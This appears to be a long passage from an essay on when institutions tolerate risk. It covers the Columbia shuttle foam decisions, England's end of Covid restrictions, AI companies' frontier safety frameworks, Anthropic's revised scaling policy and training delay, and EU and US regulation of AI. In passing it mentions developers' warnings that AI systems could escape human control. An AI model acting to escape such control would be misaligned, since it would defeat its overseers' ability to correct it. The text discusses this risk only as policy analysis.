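Vaughan's account explains how sensible people can gradually come to accept a risk they would have refused at the start. It could also excuse them too easily, because NASA had other reasons for not looking harder at the foam. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* blame schedule pressure for an atmosphere in which managers increasingly accepted parts that didn't perform as specified, on the grounds that earlier flights had gone well. Grounding the fleet to study the foam would have delayed the building of the International Space Station. A manager who minds the danger but leaves it alone to avoid a delay isn't holding back on principle.

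### What NASA could have done

NASA had the power to act before a launch, since it could refuse to fly. It was right that it couldn't easily eliminate all foam loss, because a large piece came off another part of the tank on the next flight after Columbia's, in 2005. But it could have removed the bipod foam ramps, the source of the piece that destroyed Columbia, as engineers did when they redesigned the tank after the accident.

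Once Columbia was in orbit, managers were less sure of what they could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, said at a meeting that there wasn't much they could do about the foam strike, so it wasn't really a factor during the flight. She also believed that the damage was minor, so it is hard to know how much the supposed lack of options mattered to her. But a lack of options is an odd reason for not finding out how bad the damage was. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. It concluded that sending up the shuttle Atlantis, already being prepared for launch, would have been difficult but feasible if the damage had become clear early enough.

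NASA's managers could say that they had relied on expert analysis, since engineers had used a computer model to estimate the damage and reported that the strike didn't threaten the crew. That is a better defence than having ignored the question, but the model was meant for much smaller debris. The engineers who asked for pictures of the wing also had to prove that there was a danger, although NASA normally expected people to prove that a flight was safe.

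NASA could also point out that it didn't set its own budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the White House and Congress had imposed some of the constraints that contributed to the accident. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, said the board hadn't found the shuttle inherently unsafe, according to PBS. Sean O'Keefe, who ran NASA, didn't contest the board's findings and promised to follow its recommendations as best the agency could.

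The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA had "tolerated foam problems" without enough engineering justification. "Tolerated" is the right word in everyday English. NASA may also have tolerated foam in the strict sense in the early 1980s, when engineers still thought it dangerous and chose to fly anyway, but only if they had a good enough reason to fly. By 2003 most of the managers no longer thought foam was dangerous, so they were not tolerating it in the strict sense.

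### What England stopped doing about Covid

On 21 February 2022 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced that England would drop its remaining legal restrictions against Covid. The House of Commons Library summarises the new strategy's aim as managing the disease like other respiratory illnesses while keeping deaths as low as possible. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2022) acknowledges that the pandemic was "not yet over", and the government's scientific advisers thought the future course of the virus was very uncertain.

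The plan's name, "Living with COVID-19", covers two claims. One is that nobody could get rid of the virus. Johnson told the House of Commons that it wouldn't suddenly disappear, and that waiting for the pandemic to end would mean restricting everyone's liberties for a long time. The government was resigned to the existence of Covid, which was reasonable because the virus had spread all over the world and kept changing.

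The other claim is that England should stop some of the measures that slowed the virus. The government ended the legal duty to isolate after a positive test, routine contact tracing and, from April, free tests for most people. It could have kept all three. No single measure would have stopped the epidemic, but each could prevent some infections, so ministers had the power to prevent some of the infections that followed and decided not to use it.

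The government gave several kinds of reason. Johnson said that vaccination and immunity were high, that deaths were below the level expected for the time of year, and that Omicron caused less severe illness than earlier variants. These are all reasons to think the danger had shrunk. They justify minding it less, but they don't explain why anybody should tolerate the danger that remained.

For that, Johnson (2022), in *PM statement on living with COVID*, relied on liberty, saying that the country could move "from government restrictions to personal responsibility". He also mentioned the harm restrictions had done to the economy, people's mental health and children's prospects, and complained that testing, tracing and isolation had cost £2 billion in January alone.

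Liberty is a good reason for ending the duty to isolate. A minister who thinks isolating would save lives, but that the state shouldn't confine people to their homes by law once the emergency has eased, is holding back on principle. Liberty is a weaker reason here than it is for leaving a climber alone, because an infected person who goes to work endangers colleagues too. Still, people accept a similar danger from flu, and most of them catch it at some times and pass it on at others. That is roughly the fair exchange of risks that Hansson describes.

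But the government also withdrew help from people who wanted to isolate. According to the BMA's *Living with COVID-19 response* (2022), a briefing by the British doctors' association, it stopped isolation payments, the national funding for practical help and the delivery of medicines. In March it removed the special Covid rules on sick pay. None of this gave anybody more freedom. A cleaner who could no longer afford to stay at home had less choice than before, and ending free tests made it harder for her to know whether she should stay at home.

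These cuts must therefore have been mainly about saving money. That can be a good reason, since the government could spend the £2 billion on other patients. But ministers should have defended the cuts by comparing what the support cost with the infections it prevented, and an appeal to personal responsibility doesn't do that.

### The powers the government kept

The UK Government promised to keep what it called contingency capabilities, so that it could respond if the virus became more dangerous. It kept vaccines at the centre of the plan, and ministers could still use an older public health law to bring in new restrictions. But the government repealed regulations that had let local councils close particular premises or ban events to control Covid. Councils went back to handling outbreaks with the powers they had for other infectious diseases.

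Keeping the power to act isn't much use without a way of knowing when to use it. The UK Health Security Agency's *Public reminded to stay safe as COVID-19 England restrictions lift* (2022) promised that the agency, which is responsible for protecting the public from infectious diseases, would keep looking for new variants. It would also maintain studies in hospitals and care homes, and the national infection survey, which tested a sample of households whether or not anyone felt ill. The government's willingness to pay for this monitoring suggests that it still minded the danger.

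Ministers were less clear about when they would stop tolerating the risk. They talked about responding to a new variant, but named no level of deaths or hospital admissions at which they would bring restrictions back. A fixed number chosen in February 2022 might have been wrong for a variant nobody had seen yet, but they could still have set a date for reviewing the decision. The household survey, one of the ways of noticing a change, stopped collecting samples in March 2023, about a year after the decision.

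England hasn't brought the restrictions back. This fits the government's judgement that the danger was shrinking, but it doesn't show how many people would have avoided infection if isolation pay had continued.

It is harder to say whether the government had standing to decide for everyone. It was elected, and it announced the decision in parliament, where members could question it. But the remaining danger fell most heavily on people whose immune systems responded poorly to vaccines. They couldn't do much about it by acting responsibly, because they depended on other people staying at home when ill. The plan offered them further vaccines and treatments, which is some compensation but doesn't fully make up for being unable to go to the shops without worrying.

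This decision comes closest of the three to toleration. The government minded the infections, knew it could prevent some of them, and openly gave a principled reason for ending the duty to isolate. Withdrawing support looks more like the case of the parent who thinks stopping his child's smoking isn't worth the effort, unless ministers had a better use for the money in mind.

### Which items decided the verdicts

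| Checklist item | Enschede depot | Shuttle foam | Covid in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk | Officials dealt with the breach of the permit more than the danger | Managers confused losing foam with surviving it | Continuing infections |
| Objection | Weak | Strong at first, then worn away | Yes |
| Power | Yes | Yes before launch, doubted in orbit | Yes over infections, no over the virus's existence |
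| Decision | Often none | Many small ones | Yes |
| Reasons | A move that officials hadn't yet arranged | Past success and the schedule | Liberty, lower danger and cost |
| Limit | Raised as the stock grew | Written down but not enforced | A new variant, with no figure |
| Review | No firm deadline after the 1993 inspection | Frequent, but against recent flights | Surveillance, but no set date |
| Standing | The city had legal authority but neglected the neighbours | Doubtful | Elected, but the burden was uneven |

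The verdict on Enschede was based on the lack of a decision. Officials had the power to act and even had a reason for waiting, but after 1993 nobody with authority wrote down that the city would hold off, or for how long. NASA made plenty of decisions, and the lost objection mattered most there. For Covid, the verdict depended on the government's reasons, and it was different for the duty to isolate than for the money that helped people do so.

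Asking whether the institutions had the power to act settled less than we might expect, because all three could have done something. The question was most useful for identifying what they couldn't do, such as eliminating Covid, so that this didn't become an excuse for everything else they left undone.

Objection was the hardest part of the test to apply. NASA still had a written rule against dangerous debris on the morning of Columbia's launch, so we can't rely on written objections alone. We also have to look at how people treated the rule, and even then Vaughan's account suggests there may be no particular day on which they stopped minding the risk.

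Standing was also hard to establish, especially in the astronauts' case. Unlike the people in Roombeek, they had volunteered for a dangerous job. But while Columbia was in orbit, mission control emailed its commander and pilot about the foam strike and said it was no concern for the return to Earth. The crew had agreed to the dangers of spaceflight in general, but nobody let them decide about this one for themselves.

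## Do AI developers tolerate the risks they say they accept?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems describe the dangers in advance, whereas investigators had to work out afterwards what officials at NASA and in the city of Enschede had thought about a danger. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others are building these systems even though they have warned that people could use them to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the systems could escape human control.

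At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish how they would manage such risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording is close to HSE's, so we might expect the companies to have published similar figures.

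### Setting a limit without stating it

Companies usually keep the Seoul promise by publishing safety frameworks, many of which rely on if-then rules. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in explaining the latest rewrite of its framework: a model with enough knowledge of biology to help people create dangerous weapons. Under the original rules, Anthropic had to protect such a model with stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

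A rule like this specifies when a company will do more, but not how much danger it is willing to leave in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should first state a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over some period. It compares this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

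Campos and colleagues point out that a model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remains depend on one another, so anyone who fixes two of them has also fixed the third. Suppose (the figures are invented) that without safeguards, a model would create a 2% chance each year of a disaster, and that the safeguards cut this by nine-tenths. The remaining chance is

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.002,$$

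or one in 500 a year. A company that releases the model is running that risk, whether or not anyone there has done the sum. If its next model is three times as dangerous and the safeguards are no better, the risk triples without anybody deciding that it should.

Campos and colleagues find that AI developers implicitly set their risk tolerances through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what those tolerances are. Campos and colleagues also worry that the risk will keep growing as models improve faster than safeguards. The number of containers at Enschede grew in a similar way.

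An implicit tolerance isn't evidence of toleration. It is inferred, as in Starr's method, from the risks a company leaves in place, and directors who have never calculated those risks may know as little about them as Nora does. Campos and colleagues also say that developers have few precautions available against the worst dangers, so in practice they control the risk mainly by how capable they make their models. A developer that can't improve its safeguards therefore still has the power to reduce the risk, by building a weaker model or waiting.

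### Twelve frameworks, marked out of 100

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

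The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards.

Setting a risk tolerance was one of the weakest areas. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The details are more informative than the marks:

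| Company | What it says it wants to avoid | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Described catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | How likely a catastrophe may be |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | What chance of this it would accept |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | Any tolerance for losing control of a system |
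| Google DeepMind | A "heightened risk of severe harm" | What "heightened" and "severe" mean |

None of the twelve companies combined a severity of harm with a probability, as HSE does when it sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of members of the public dying in industrial accidents. The companies' lists of catastrophes are some evidence that they object to the risks, but almost everyone objects to thousands of deaths. To show where it would stop, a company has to state what probability of those deaths is too high.

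The companies also scored close to zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept. This affects whether they are entitled to decide, because the people who would die in a catastrophe are mostly not their employees or customers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, and that developers should at least consult the public until then.

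Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they marked companies' documents, not their behaviour. A company can therefore score badly because it publishes little about its careful work, or score well on promises it breaks. (xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without the model card that would have reported them.) The marking standard comes from Campos and colleagues, who also work at SaferAI, and is deliberately more demanding than current practice. The gaps in the table, however, do not depend on the marks.

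European law gives companies a reason to fill them. A developer of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and must then supply its framework to the EU's AI Office. Raman and colleagues quote the second draft of the Code, from December 2024, which asked each company to state the conditions under which it would not go ahead with developing or deploying a model. There were two such conditions:

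- The company's precautions can't keep the risk below an unacceptable level.
- The risk is already below that level, but the company hasn't dealt with it appropriately.

The second condition resembles ALARP, because a company couldn't stop taking precautions just because it was under the limit. A signatory that failed either condition would have to hold the model back. But under the draft, the company would write the conditions itself, and these are easier to satisfy than a limit set by a regulator.

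California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes the developer's promises more believable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first framework, its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, set an unusually clear limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause unilaterally.

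Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason, which we can set out in steps:

1. The danger to the world depends on what several developers do.
2. If one of them paused while the others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace.
3. The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.
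5. So Anthropic shouldn't promise to pause whatever the others do.

Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes a list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The argument supports "we shouldn't", but "we cannot" needs a separate reason. Anthropic gives one in its announcement, where it says that some of the safeguards needed for future models may be impossible for a company to build alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, says that meeting a security standard designed to stop the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

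That is a good reason to think Anthropic can't build the safeguards by itself. But under its old promise, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't build them, and a developer can pause without help from the intelligence services. Anthropic accepted this in April 2026, when it updated the policy to clarify that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. So it isn't resigned to the danger from its own models, though it may be resigned to the danger from other developers' models.

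Version 3.0 does well on several other items of the checklist, which are good signs that Anthropic objects to the risk. Anthropic distinguishes the danger that remains after its precautions from the danger its models add to what rivals are doing anyway. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether the benefits justify the risks, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as bad. It also keeps working to reduce the risk. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026, nearly three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

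The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model goes ahead. If they rely heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. This is better than a signature from someone who can't refuse, but outside reviewers can only comment, and nobody in the procedure represents the public.

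The weakest item is the limit, which now depends on competitors. Anthropic makes commitments for three situations:

- If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the danger, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

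Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor. That may be the usual situation, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

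Some readers felt that Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and said that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy in the first place if that was what it meant. This seems a fair complaint about the promise, but whether keeping the promise would have made anyone safer is a separate question.

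### Would stopping make things worse?

In the earlier example of five haulage firms, one firm's leaving made the town less safe only if a worse firm was likely enough to take its place. Anthropic's rivals are already building AI, so they don't need to take its place. If Anthropic stopped, the effect on safety would depend on how those rivals behaved.

Let \(a\) be the danger from Anthropic's own models. Let \(b\) be the danger its stopping would add, because less careful companies would take over its customers and the world would lose its safety research and good example. Let \(c\) be the danger that would disappear because rivals no longer had to keep up with it. The change in the total is

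$$-a + b - c,$$

so stopping makes the world less safe only if \(b\) is greater than \(a + c\). Suppose that \(a\) is 2 percentage points, \(b\) is 2.5 and \(c\) is 1. Then stopping lowers the danger by half a point, although the harm from losing Anthropic's influence is bigger than the harm its own models do. Anthropic's argument in the policy mentions \(b\) but not \(c\), and gives no figure for either.

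There is some reason to think that \(c\) matters. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to improve their safety practices by showing that good ones are possible, but also encourages them to build faster by building ever more powerful models. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough.

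The size of \(b\) depends partly on whether a company must lead to have any influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who quotes Anthropic as saying "you can't do safety from second place". But thezvi says Amodei has since accepted that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down without losing all of its influence, and the case for keeping up with the leaders is weaker than the case for staying in business.

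A company that compares its risk with its rivals' can also miss the danger they create together, because its own figures don't show it. If several companies each add a similar amount of danger, each can truthfully say that the others would create most of it anyway. If they all treat this as a reason to go ahead, they will together create all of it, like Glover's bandits. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this because the company has to publish the total danger, not only the small amount it adds.

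If Anthropic sincerely believes that stopping its AI work would make the world more dangerous, it isn't tolerating the risk. It is like the councillor who leaves the chlorine store open because the alternative is a dozen more dangerous sheds. Anthropic would be tolerating the risk only if it thought that stopping would make people safer and carried on for some other principled reason, such as the diseases AI might help to cure. Even then, it would also be imposing the risk on other people. If it carried on mainly to protect its revenue, it would only be imposing the risk.

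The policy allows Anthropic to rely on the behaviour of its rivals, on the benefits of AI, or on both. Readers of its Risk Reports should therefore check whether Anthropic's justification would still hold if one of these reasons were false. As written in February, version 3.0 looks mostly like a decision to go on creating a risk because Anthropic is resigned to what its rivals will do.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

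OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came second in the assessment, one point behind Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues describe it as it stood in 2025. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical, and it commits to "halt further development" at the Critical thresholds. For an AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold is a jump in ability as large as the one between OpenAI's earlier models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

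This limit is better than most because outsiders could argue about whether OpenAI had reached it. By promising to halt, OpenAI also implies that it believes it can, so it can't easily claim to be resigned to the danger from its own models.

But OpenAI's framework has gaps in the same places as Anthropic's. It doesn't address whether OpenAI would withdraw a model that people were already using. It defines severe harm but doesn't say how probable that harm would have to be before OpenAI refused to continue. It also includes a clause that lets OpenAI judge its safeguards against those of competitors. A reader could therefore tell that OpenAI minded the danger and had the power to stop adding to it, but not how much danger it would tolerate, or whether it would keep its limit once a competitor had exceeded the same limit.

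### Asking everyone to slow down

A developer that carries on because of its rivals can try to get them to slow down too. Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called on the whole industry to do so and give safety measures time to catch up. On 30 November he published a second part, announcing that Anthropic had already begun to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

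He also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic has power over its own share of the risk. In February it warned that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. By November it had paused one stage of its work without waiting for anyone, so it evidently thinks at least a short pause is worth the disadvantage. The February argument is much stronger against a permanent exit than against a short delay.

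WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If he thought a pause was only infeasible, he might be resigned to going on, but he also thinks it undesirable, so he wouldn't choose it if he could. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he added, "we would stop". So he thinks Anthropic could stop, and he has named a limit, though only Anthropic can tell when it has changed its mind.

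He sounds less resigned about the speed of development. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. His proposal is like the haulage firm's request that the council ban everyone, and it makes sense only if he believes that companies and lawmakers can together slow development. They may have more power to do so than the February policy suggested. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies all waited three months, they would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and none of them would fall behind the others.

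If Amodei is sincere, Anthropic is neither tolerating the speed of the industry nor resigned to it, because it is trying to slow the industry down. But Anthropic is also part of that industry. The same news report says that METR, a non-profit that Anthropic invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

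Critics question how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also listed a delay as a risk to investors in the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models in November.

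The filing supports Anthropic too. As Tech Trenches concedes, a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement to investors, so Anthropic probably did move the date. But we still can't tell whether it gave up anything it would miss. Its shares rose by nearly 16% on the day of the announcement, though perhaps partly because index funds had to buy them then.

Some doubts concern the law Anthropic says it wants. Calvin complained in October that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In the November essay he opposed a broad override of state laws. We will learn more from the bills Anthropic supports, especially from whether it still supports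 a bill that would block one of its own models.

### The developers' best reply

A developer could accept most of these criticisms and still defend its refusal to name a figure. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the danger was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. A company that published "one in 500" would be making the number up, and HSE itself warned against spurious precision.

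The reply is right about the measurements, but a company can set a limit without them. Even if it doesn't know how dangerous its latest model is, it can say that it would refuse to run a one in 1,000 chance of killing thousands of people. It would then have to explain why it believed the model's risk was below the limit, and if it couldn't, that would be a reason to wait. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether their risks are low enough, while British nuclear operators also have to convince inspectors who can refuse them a licence.

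Anthropic has a better defence of its decision to drop the old promise. It had left the safeguards for its most dangerous future models largely undefined, and it says it could have defined them so that they were easy to meet, which would have kept the promise on paper but defeated its purpose. Instead it admitted that it might go ahead without the safeguards it recommends to everyone. Readers of the new policy can learn more about what Anthropic will do than they could have from the old one with its key safeguards left vague, and they can object to it.

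Developers can add that the size of the danger depends on the choices people make. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". If that is true, and if careful companies make better choices than careless ones, it matters a great deal who builds AI. Thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Good management prevents many accidents with today's systems, but it may not be enough for systems much more capable than the people managing them.

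Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety by January. If the safeguards aren't ready and a rival has already started training, the company will have to choose between its standards and its competitive position.

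## Do governments and the public tolerate AI risk?

An AI developer that worries about its rivals can slow down, warn people and ask for a law, while a government can pass that law and make the rivals slow down too. Governments therefore have a harder time claiming that they can do nothing, which makes them clearer candidates for toleration than developers. But a government that leaves AI companies alone may instead think that the danger is small, or that the benefits are so much larger that there is little to put up with.

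### Brussels starts with questions

European lawmakers expressed their objection to AI risk in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that she also praised AI's "extraordinary benefits". The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which suggests that it is not indifferent to these risks.

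Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can keep a model away from European customers, but the model could still harm people in Europe if a company in California lost control of it. British nuclear inspectors were in a similar position with the French reactors across the Channel. The Commission has more leverage than they had, because a developer might make a model safer everywhere to avoid losing its European customers. It also doesn't seem to have given up on reducing the remaining danger. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that Brussels was hoping for a global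 deal on AI after the American midterm elections.

The Commission's AI Office first used its powers in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th.) It asked some developers about their security, their use of independent testers and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 others about their training data. If the answers aren't good enough, it can test a model itself. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

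It is too early to call this toleration, because an authority that is still finding out whether it needs to act hasn't decided to hold back. It could become something worse, as it did at Enschede, where officials told the fireworks company to apply for a new permit and then waited nearly three years for the application. Some researchers and campaigners feared that the Commission would be slow too, and urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Those six months end in February 2027.

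If the Commission does hold back, whether it is tolerating the risk will depend on its reasons. In July, after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A commissioner who leaves a dangerous model on sale because she is afraid of Trump isn't tolerating the danger. She might be if she wanted to spare European workers a trade war, just as Tom might drop his campaign to spare the town another quarrel. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart, and there is no public evidence that Trump's threats have affected any decision about AI.

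The EU has made a clearer decision to wait on the rules for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. They minded the risks enough to write the rules, and they set new dates when they could have let the rules start on time. They were tolerating the risks if they wanted to give companies a fair chance to prepare, but not if they just gave in to lobbying.

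The EU is probably tolerating some AI risks already. It objects to the danger from the most advanced models but hasn't yet shown how much of that danger it would leave in place once it had the facts.

### Washington and the brakes

The United States has more power over AI risk than the EU, because most of the leading developers are American. Members of Congress evidently think they could use that power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other lawmakers want developers to fit models with a kill switch to shut them down when the risk is severe.

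The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

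The accord is some evidence of an objection to the risk, since auditing a company's safety controls would be pointless if nothing could go wrong. But on the day of the signing Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". He had already rejected calls for guardrails by saying that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president. Somebody who believed that AI was beyond anyone's control wouldn't say that, so Trump isn't resigned to the risk.

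It is harder to tell whether he objects to the risk. He may think it is small, in which case he has nothing to tolerate and the accord is just an easy precaution. Or he may think the risk is real but that if America slowed down, China would overtake it, which would be more dangerous still. Then he would be like the councillor who leaves the chlorine store open because the alternative is a dozen worse sheds. (Häggström (2025) replies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world.) He would be tolerating the risk only if he thought that slowing down would make people safer and refused to do it on principle, perhaps because he believes the state shouldn't tell companies what to build.

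Trump's words fit best with the view that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers. "Stifle" and "brakes" both refer to what the country would lose by slowing down, and neither shows how big he thinks the danger is. People who favour an activity for its benefits can still deplore its risks, as the waterworks director could after doing her sum. If Trump does, we would expect him to look for ways to keep the benefits while reducing the danger. The accord could be one, but the government gave up nothing by signing it. We would learn more if a company broke its promise and the government had to decide whether to make the accord law.

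Under the president's current policy, the federal government seems to be backing AI more than tolerating its risks. Sanders plainly objects, though, and a later Congress might agree with him.

### What people tell pollsters

Voters could make their governments do more but don't, and some people conclude that they have accepted the risk. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls society's neglect of the danger "a moral choice we are making collectively, by inaction". (He invests in AI companies and wants an international scientific body like the one for climate change.) But "we" obscures differences between people, as it does with road deaths. To find out what the public's inaction means, we have to know whether people mind the risk, think they could do anything about it, and want somebody to step in.

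Many Americans are concerned about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned. Its report, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited, while most of the rest felt both equally. In the same survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits to society as high.

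In a Pew survey from August 2024, nearly six in ten respondents said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. In the 2025 survey, about 61% wanted more control.

Support for intervention is higher still. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%. The wording favoured the rules, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, asked 2,000 adults a more pointed question, and 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it.

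These surveys have two limits. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so somebody who worries about her job or fake videos would count as concerned even if she had never thought about extinction. The surveys also all predate September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Before then, much of the public may have been more like Nora than Rosa.

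High concern and little control suggest resignation, but we can't get the number of resigned people by putting the two results side by side. Suppose that 50% of people are concerned and 60% feel they have little control. The share who are both could be as high as 50%. It could also be as low as

$$50\% + 60\% - 100\% = 10\%,$$

if most of those who feel powerless are people who aren't worried. To find out, a pollster has to ask the same people both questions and count the ones who answer yes to both.

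### Resigned shoppers

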